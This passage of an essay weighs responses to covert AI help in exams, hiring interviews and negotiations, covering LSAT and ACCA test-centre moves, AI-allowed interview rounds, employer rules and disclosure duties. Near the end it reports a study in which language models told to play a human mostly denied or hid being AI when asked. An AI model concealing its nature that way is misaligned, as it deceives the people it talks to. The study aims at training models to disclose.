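In February 2026, Susan Krinsky, executive vice president of the Law School Admission Council, announced that almost everyone would have to take the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools, in a test centre from August. Her announcement, *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, gave security as the main reason and didn't mention AI. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to companies that sold cheating services for the remote test in mainland China.

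About 40% of test takers had been sitting the LSAT remotely, but they accounted for most "score holds," which are results LSAC delays for security reasons. A remote test taker was therefore more than one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a test centre. But a hold doesn't prove cheating, so these figures don't measure how much more cheating happened at home.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, was more explicit about technology. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA stopped selling remote versions of its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, and moved its scheduled exams to centres from March 2026. Students can still take them remotely in countries where ACCA has no centre. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, blamed increasingly sophisticated cheating. Kingsley Napley's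 *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA thought AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point."

Neither organization thinks exam centres stop all cheating. Krinsky wrote that in-centre testing "is not a panacea," and The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns* quotes Brand on people writing formulas up their arms. But a hidden answer window is much harder to use on an exam centre's computer.

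These are written exams, and the LSAT's main part is multiple choice, so they don't involve live conversation. A supervised room would help at least as much in an oral exam, because the examiner could see whether the examinee was reading from something. The LSAT's separate writing section is still taken at home, according to Magoosh, although a language model could write the whole answer.

### Who pays for supervision

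Most LSAT takers live fairly close to a test centre. In LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), Jackie Kumaran, LSAC's head of test operations, reported that 93% of people who took the November 2025 test in the domestic region lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. Remote testing was still available then, so these figures should include people who would have found travel difficult.

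Distance is only part of the cost, however. A student who lives two hours away and has no car may need a train ticket and a hotel room, a worry that one person raised in The Daily Texan's *National law school admissions test removes remote option* (2026). LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* lists four groups who may still test remotely:

- people whose disability accommodations require it
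- people more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space
- American military personnel stationed abroad, and their families
- people whose centre closes unexpectedly

None of these covers someone who can't afford the trip. The distance exception applies only in the United States, its territories and Canada, so a student elsewhere could face a longer journey and have no right to ask for the exception.

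Disabled people may benefit from a remote exam or a well-equipped test centre, depending on their needs. LSAC prefers remote testing for someone who uses a human reader, because reading aloud would disturb others in the room. Its centres offer screen readers, voice recognition and magnification software, but test takers have to request these in advance. ACCA offers disabled students extra support inside its centres, while Kingsley Napley reports that medical needs can also justify a remote exam.

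Some ACCA students complained that there were too few exam centres, according to PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. VICTVS, which runs remote exams, argued that many candidates would lose access altogether. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real for anyone who can't travel. An exam board could reduce it by paying for travel or renting supervised rooms in more towns.

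### In-person rounds for job candidates

Employers can hold one round of interviews in person and the others by video. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round in person "to make sure the fundamentals are there," according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He also called the ability to write better code with AI an asset. Entrepreneur's *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* reports that the consulting firm McKinsey asks hiring managers to meet candidates in person at least once before making an offer.

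One such round can undo much of the harm from covert AI use. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 30 of whom were able, about 54 passed a remote interview when 30% of each group used AI covertly, and only 46% of those who passed were able. Suppose the employer invites all 54 to a second interview in person, without AI, which 80% of the able candidates and 20% of the others pass. If luck in one round doesn't affect the other, about 78% of those who pass both rounds are able. If nobody had used AI in the first round, that share would be 87%, and the employer would have invited only 38 people to the second.

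An employer that can bring in only five people gets less protection. If it picks them at random from the 54, an average of 2.3 will be able candidates, compared with 3.2 if nobody had cheated. The employer can reject most of the covert users in the in-person round, but it won't see the able candidates who lost their places to them.

Traveling to an interview can also cost candidates money. Even if the employer buys the train ticket, someone who looks after a parent or is paid by the hour may lose a day's income. Rumage notes that flying candidates in isn't always practical. Even so, The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that big technology companies might find it easier to bring back in-person interviews than to introduce anti-cheating policies.

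### Interviews that allow AI

If an interviewer lets everyone use AI, candidates have much less reason to hide it. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* first reported that Meta had told employees it would let some candidates use an AI assistant in coding interviews. In an internal post quoted in CIOTechOutlook's *Meta Lets Candidates Use AI in Interviews, Reflects SV Trend*, Meta argued that this was closer to the job and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective" (an LLM is a large language model).

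Exponent, a company that prepares people for interviews, describes coding interviews that include an AI assistant in *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). Meta has used this format since October 2025 for one of the two coding rounds in its final stage. Candidates get 60 minutes to fix a bug in a multi-file project, add the main missing part and then make the program more efficient. The assistant answers in a chat panel but can't edit the files, and candidates can choose between models from several companies. Interviewers judge problem solving, code quality, communication and how well candidates verify the work. The other coding round doesn't allow AI, so Meta tests how candidates code both with and without it.

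Google is piloting a similar round for junior and mid-level engineers on some American teams. Candidates read, debug and improve existing code with help from Google's model, Gemini. Interviewers assess how well candidates write prompts, check the output and find mistakes. Canva, a design software company, has expected candidates for several engineering roles to use AI since June 2025. It replaced its interview questions with vaguer, more realistic problems that a single prompt couldn't solve. It will probably have to keep replacing them, because a problem that was too hard for the AI models of June 2025 may be easy for today's.

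In this format, the interviewer judges whether the candidate can explain code that the permitted assistant wrote, but on a video call a second, hidden assistant could write the explanation. Cristina Flaschen, who founded the software company Pandium, avoids this by holding her two-hour coding test in person. She told Rumage that almost every applicant in the past couple of years had used AI in the test. Applicants have to talk through their thinking with her engineers and debug the code, and she would almost certainly reject someone who typed the engineers' questions into a chatbot.

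Asking candidates to change the work is a better test than asking them only to explain it. An interviewer could say halfway through that the program must now handle a million users instead of a thousand, and watch which parts the candidate decides to rewrite. Rumage describes a recruiter, Dominick Prevete, who prefers to ask engineers about the first thing that went wrong with a system they built, because he expects an AI to describe a project that went perfectly. I doubt this still works well, since a candidate can tell the model to include a failure. But an invented failure is a plain lie about the candidate's experience, which a former colleague might be able to expose.

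Allowing AI in an interview round also has drawbacks. The employer has to write harder questions and train interviewers, and it learns nothing about candidates' unaided skill from that round. Candidates who can't afford to practise with the best tools may do worse. Exponent advises people to get used to Gemini before a Google interview, which is easier for someone whose current employer already pays for it.

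### What employers forbid

Many employers still ban live help, and some allow it only in certain rounds. Anthropic used to require applicants to agree not to use an AI assistant when writing their applications, according to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*. In July 2025 it introduced separate rules for each stage (Fortune, 2025). Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants may use AI to polish a résumé they drafted themselves and to practise for interviews. They may not use it in live interviews unless the company says otherwise, and anyone who needs an accommodation should tell the recruiter early.

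Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* bars help from AI, other people and "outside resources" during interviews and assessments, unless the company instructs candidates to use it. The ban therefore applies equally to software and to a friend speaking through an earpiece. McKinsey's stricter rule for virtual assessments requires candidates to be alone, use one screen and avoid external apps, websites, calculators and prepared notes. If they break the rule, McKinsey may withdraw an offer or take legal action. Taken literally, the ban on external apps would cover a separate captioning program, so a deaf candidate who needed one would have to arrange an exception first.

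Datadog (2026), a software company, holds AI-assisted coding interviews for certain roles and tells candidates well in advance. It forbids AI in all other live interviews. Candidates agree to the policy by taking part in its hiring process, and the company may disqualify them for misusing AI or for "failure to disclose" it. But the policy doesn't specify when candidates should disclose AI use or to whom. A candidate who relies on captions would reasonably wonder whether to mention them, and whether doing so would count as admitting a breach.

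These rules depend mostly on candidates' honesty, since the employer usually can't see a second device. They still help people who want to comply, because "AI is allowed in this round" leaves less room for excuses than a general appeal to be authentic. The rules should also cover what interviewers do when they suspect a violation. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that his agency tends to end the interview. He listens for delays, very formal language and phrases such as "That's a good question." Honest candidates can show those signs too, so asking another question would be fairer than ending the interview.

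### Asking at the start

The simplest option is for the other party to ask. Suppose the van seller begins the call with, "Will any software be suggesting what you say to me, or working out what I'd accept?" A buyer who would otherwise have kept quiet about an AI adviser then has to tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie.

Asking whether the buyer is using AI matters even though the seller can't check the answer. A false "no" is a lie that the usual defences of bluffing don't cover, and it can also be a misrepresentation in law. If the buyer refuses to answer, the seller can say less about why the van has to be sold by Friday.

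A buyer using only captions would have to answer yes to "Are you using AI?", and a buyer who planned to switch the software on two minutes later could truthfully answer no. The seller's question avoids both problems, but the seller would need to ask separately whether anything is recording the call.

An organization can put the question in writing so that interviewers don't have to remember to ask it. It would do better to ask for both a promise before the interview and a confirmation afterwards that the candidate kept it. The confirmation is easier to prove false because it describes what happened. It also gives someone who panicked and used a prompt a chance to admit it.

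A reciprocal rule requires both sides to disclose AI assistance. An interviewer might say, "I have no software suggesting my questions or rating your answers. Do you have any suggesting yours?" If the interviewer does have such software, they must say so first. This is fairer than demanding candour only from the candidate. It may also make admitting AI use less damaging, since the "AI" label in the bargaining game hurt players much less when everyone had it.

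Under its hiring policy, Anthropic tells candidates that it uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but not to make hiring decisions, and it expects them to be equally open in following its rules. But this describes the hiring process as a whole, so a candidate who wants to know whether the interviewer is reading suggested questions in a particular call would still have to ask. The candidate also has little power to object, because the employer wrote the rules for both of them.

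### Duties on software makers and meeting platforms

People who have never heard of live AI assistance won't know to ask about it. A law could require the software to warn them, for example by playing a tone or posting a message in the call's chat whenever it starts suggesting answers. The maker would have to build this warning only once.

Such a notice would be easy to avoid. The answers appear on the user's screen without any connection to the other person's, so the warning has to travel through the call. A user could mute the tone or run the software on a phone. A skilled user could build an assistant from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. The requirement would work best for ordinary business products, whose makers have customers and a reputation to protect.

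A limit on marketing would be easier to enforce, because regulators can find the evidence on company websites without catching any users. Rumage notes that Cluely, Interview Coder and other products claim that other people in a meeting can't detect them, even during screen sharing. The law could forbid companies to sell or advertise the ability to hide a window from screen sharing for secret use in interviews and exams. It shouldn't ban all hidden windows, since presenters use them for speaking notes and private messages. Companies would respond with vaguer advertising, much as Cluely did when it dropped its slogan about cheating, but vaguer advertising would still be less tempting to people who weren't already looking for these products.

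Meeting platforms can alert everyone when a participant turns on the platform's own transcription or when a note-taking bot joins. They can't reliably detect a program that takes sound directly from the user's computer, and they can't detect a phone beside it at all. People might then wrongly take the absence of an alert to mean that nobody has help. A platform could instead ask each person on joining whether software will suggest what they say, and show the answers next to their names. It couldn't verify the answers, but everyone would be asked, even if no other participant thought to ask.

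### Making models admit that they are AI

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, propose in *Disclosure by Design* that models should disclose that they are AI whenever someone directly asks, whatever character a company has told them to play. Developers would train this behavior into the model, making it harder to remove than a label on a chat window, which depends on the company that sets up the chatbot and which a fraudster can leave out.

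The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in text, and two of those in speech as well. They asked 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different sets of instructions, and repeated each combination 10 times. That made 7,000 text tests per model. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure, so an evasive joke counted as a failure.

In tests by Gausen and colleagues, most models with ordinary instructions to be helpful disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave them a human character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of the text models disclosed it less than half the time. When the instructions also told them not to say they were AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of tests. Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. The tests covered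 only single questions in English, and newer models may behave differently, but the results show that a model that discloses under ordinary instructions may not do so when a company wants to hide that it is AI. Gausen and colleagues recommend training models to treat disclosure as a rule that a company's instructions can't override.

Requiring an AI to admit that it is an AI when asked would help a van seller who is bargaining with an AI agent, but not one whose buyer is reading out the same model's words. If the seller asks, "Are you a human?", the buyer can truthfully say yes. If the seller asks whether the buyer is using software, the model may pick up the question and write an honest answer, but the buyer decides whether to read it out. Developers could also train models not to draft false denials, though the buyer could still say "no" without the model's help.

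Watermarks, which Gausen and colleagues discuss as another way of identifying AI output, have a similar limit. A watermark in synthetic speech disappears when a person says the words in their own voice. A watermark hidden in word choice might survive if the person reads a long text word for word, but probably not if they rephrase a short answer.

### Matching the options to the conversation

| Option | Who has to act | What it protects | Main cost | Without detection |
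|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room and device | Organizer | The meaning of a result | Travel and access | Works well if staff control devices |
| Open use of AI | Organizer | Fair comparison between candidates | New questions, and no measure of unaided skill | Works for the permitted tool |
| Direct question | Other party | People who know to ask | A few seconds | Works on people unwilling to lie |
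| Written or reciprocal statement | Both sides | People who wouldn't think to ask | Some paperwork | Works on people unwilling to lie |
| Built-in notice | Software maker | People who know nothing about the software | Interruptions | Works only on products that comply |
| Limits on marketing | Software maker and regulator | The public, indirectly | Restrictions on advertising | Works, because advertising is public |
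| Models that admit to being AI | Developer and the person asking | People talking directly to AI | Less convincing role-play | Doesn't cover human speakers |

For job interviews, the best combination is probably one round that openly allows AI and a later round in person, with the employer paying for travel. The employer can then see how well candidates work with AI and what they can do alone, and has little need to judge their eye movements for signs of hidden AI use. If the job never requires unaided work, the in-person round can allow AI too, as Flaschen's does. A small company that can't pay for travel should at least state its AI rule for each round and use a reciprocal statement.

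Exams that license people or decide who gets a place need supervision more than a promise from the examinee, because the people who rely on the result never meet the examinee. For an oral exam, the examiner could travel to the examinee or question them by video while a supervisor sits with them in a local centre. Exam boards should pay for these arrangements so that the cost doesn't fall on the people who live furthest away. A written statement is enough for low-stakes practice tests.

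For two people negotiating, the best approach is for each to ask the other directly whether they are using AI assistance, because nobody can make them meet in a supervised room and a private buyer won't usually have signed anything beforehand. A dealer should raise the subject, since a private seller may not know to. An online marketplace can require this of dealers who sell through it.

In everyday conversation, formal rules would do more harm than good. If someone's replies sound odd, a friend can ask why, and a person who values the friendship has good reason to answer honestly. A nervous speaker at a public meeting shouldn't have to sign a declaration about AI use before asking the mayor a question.
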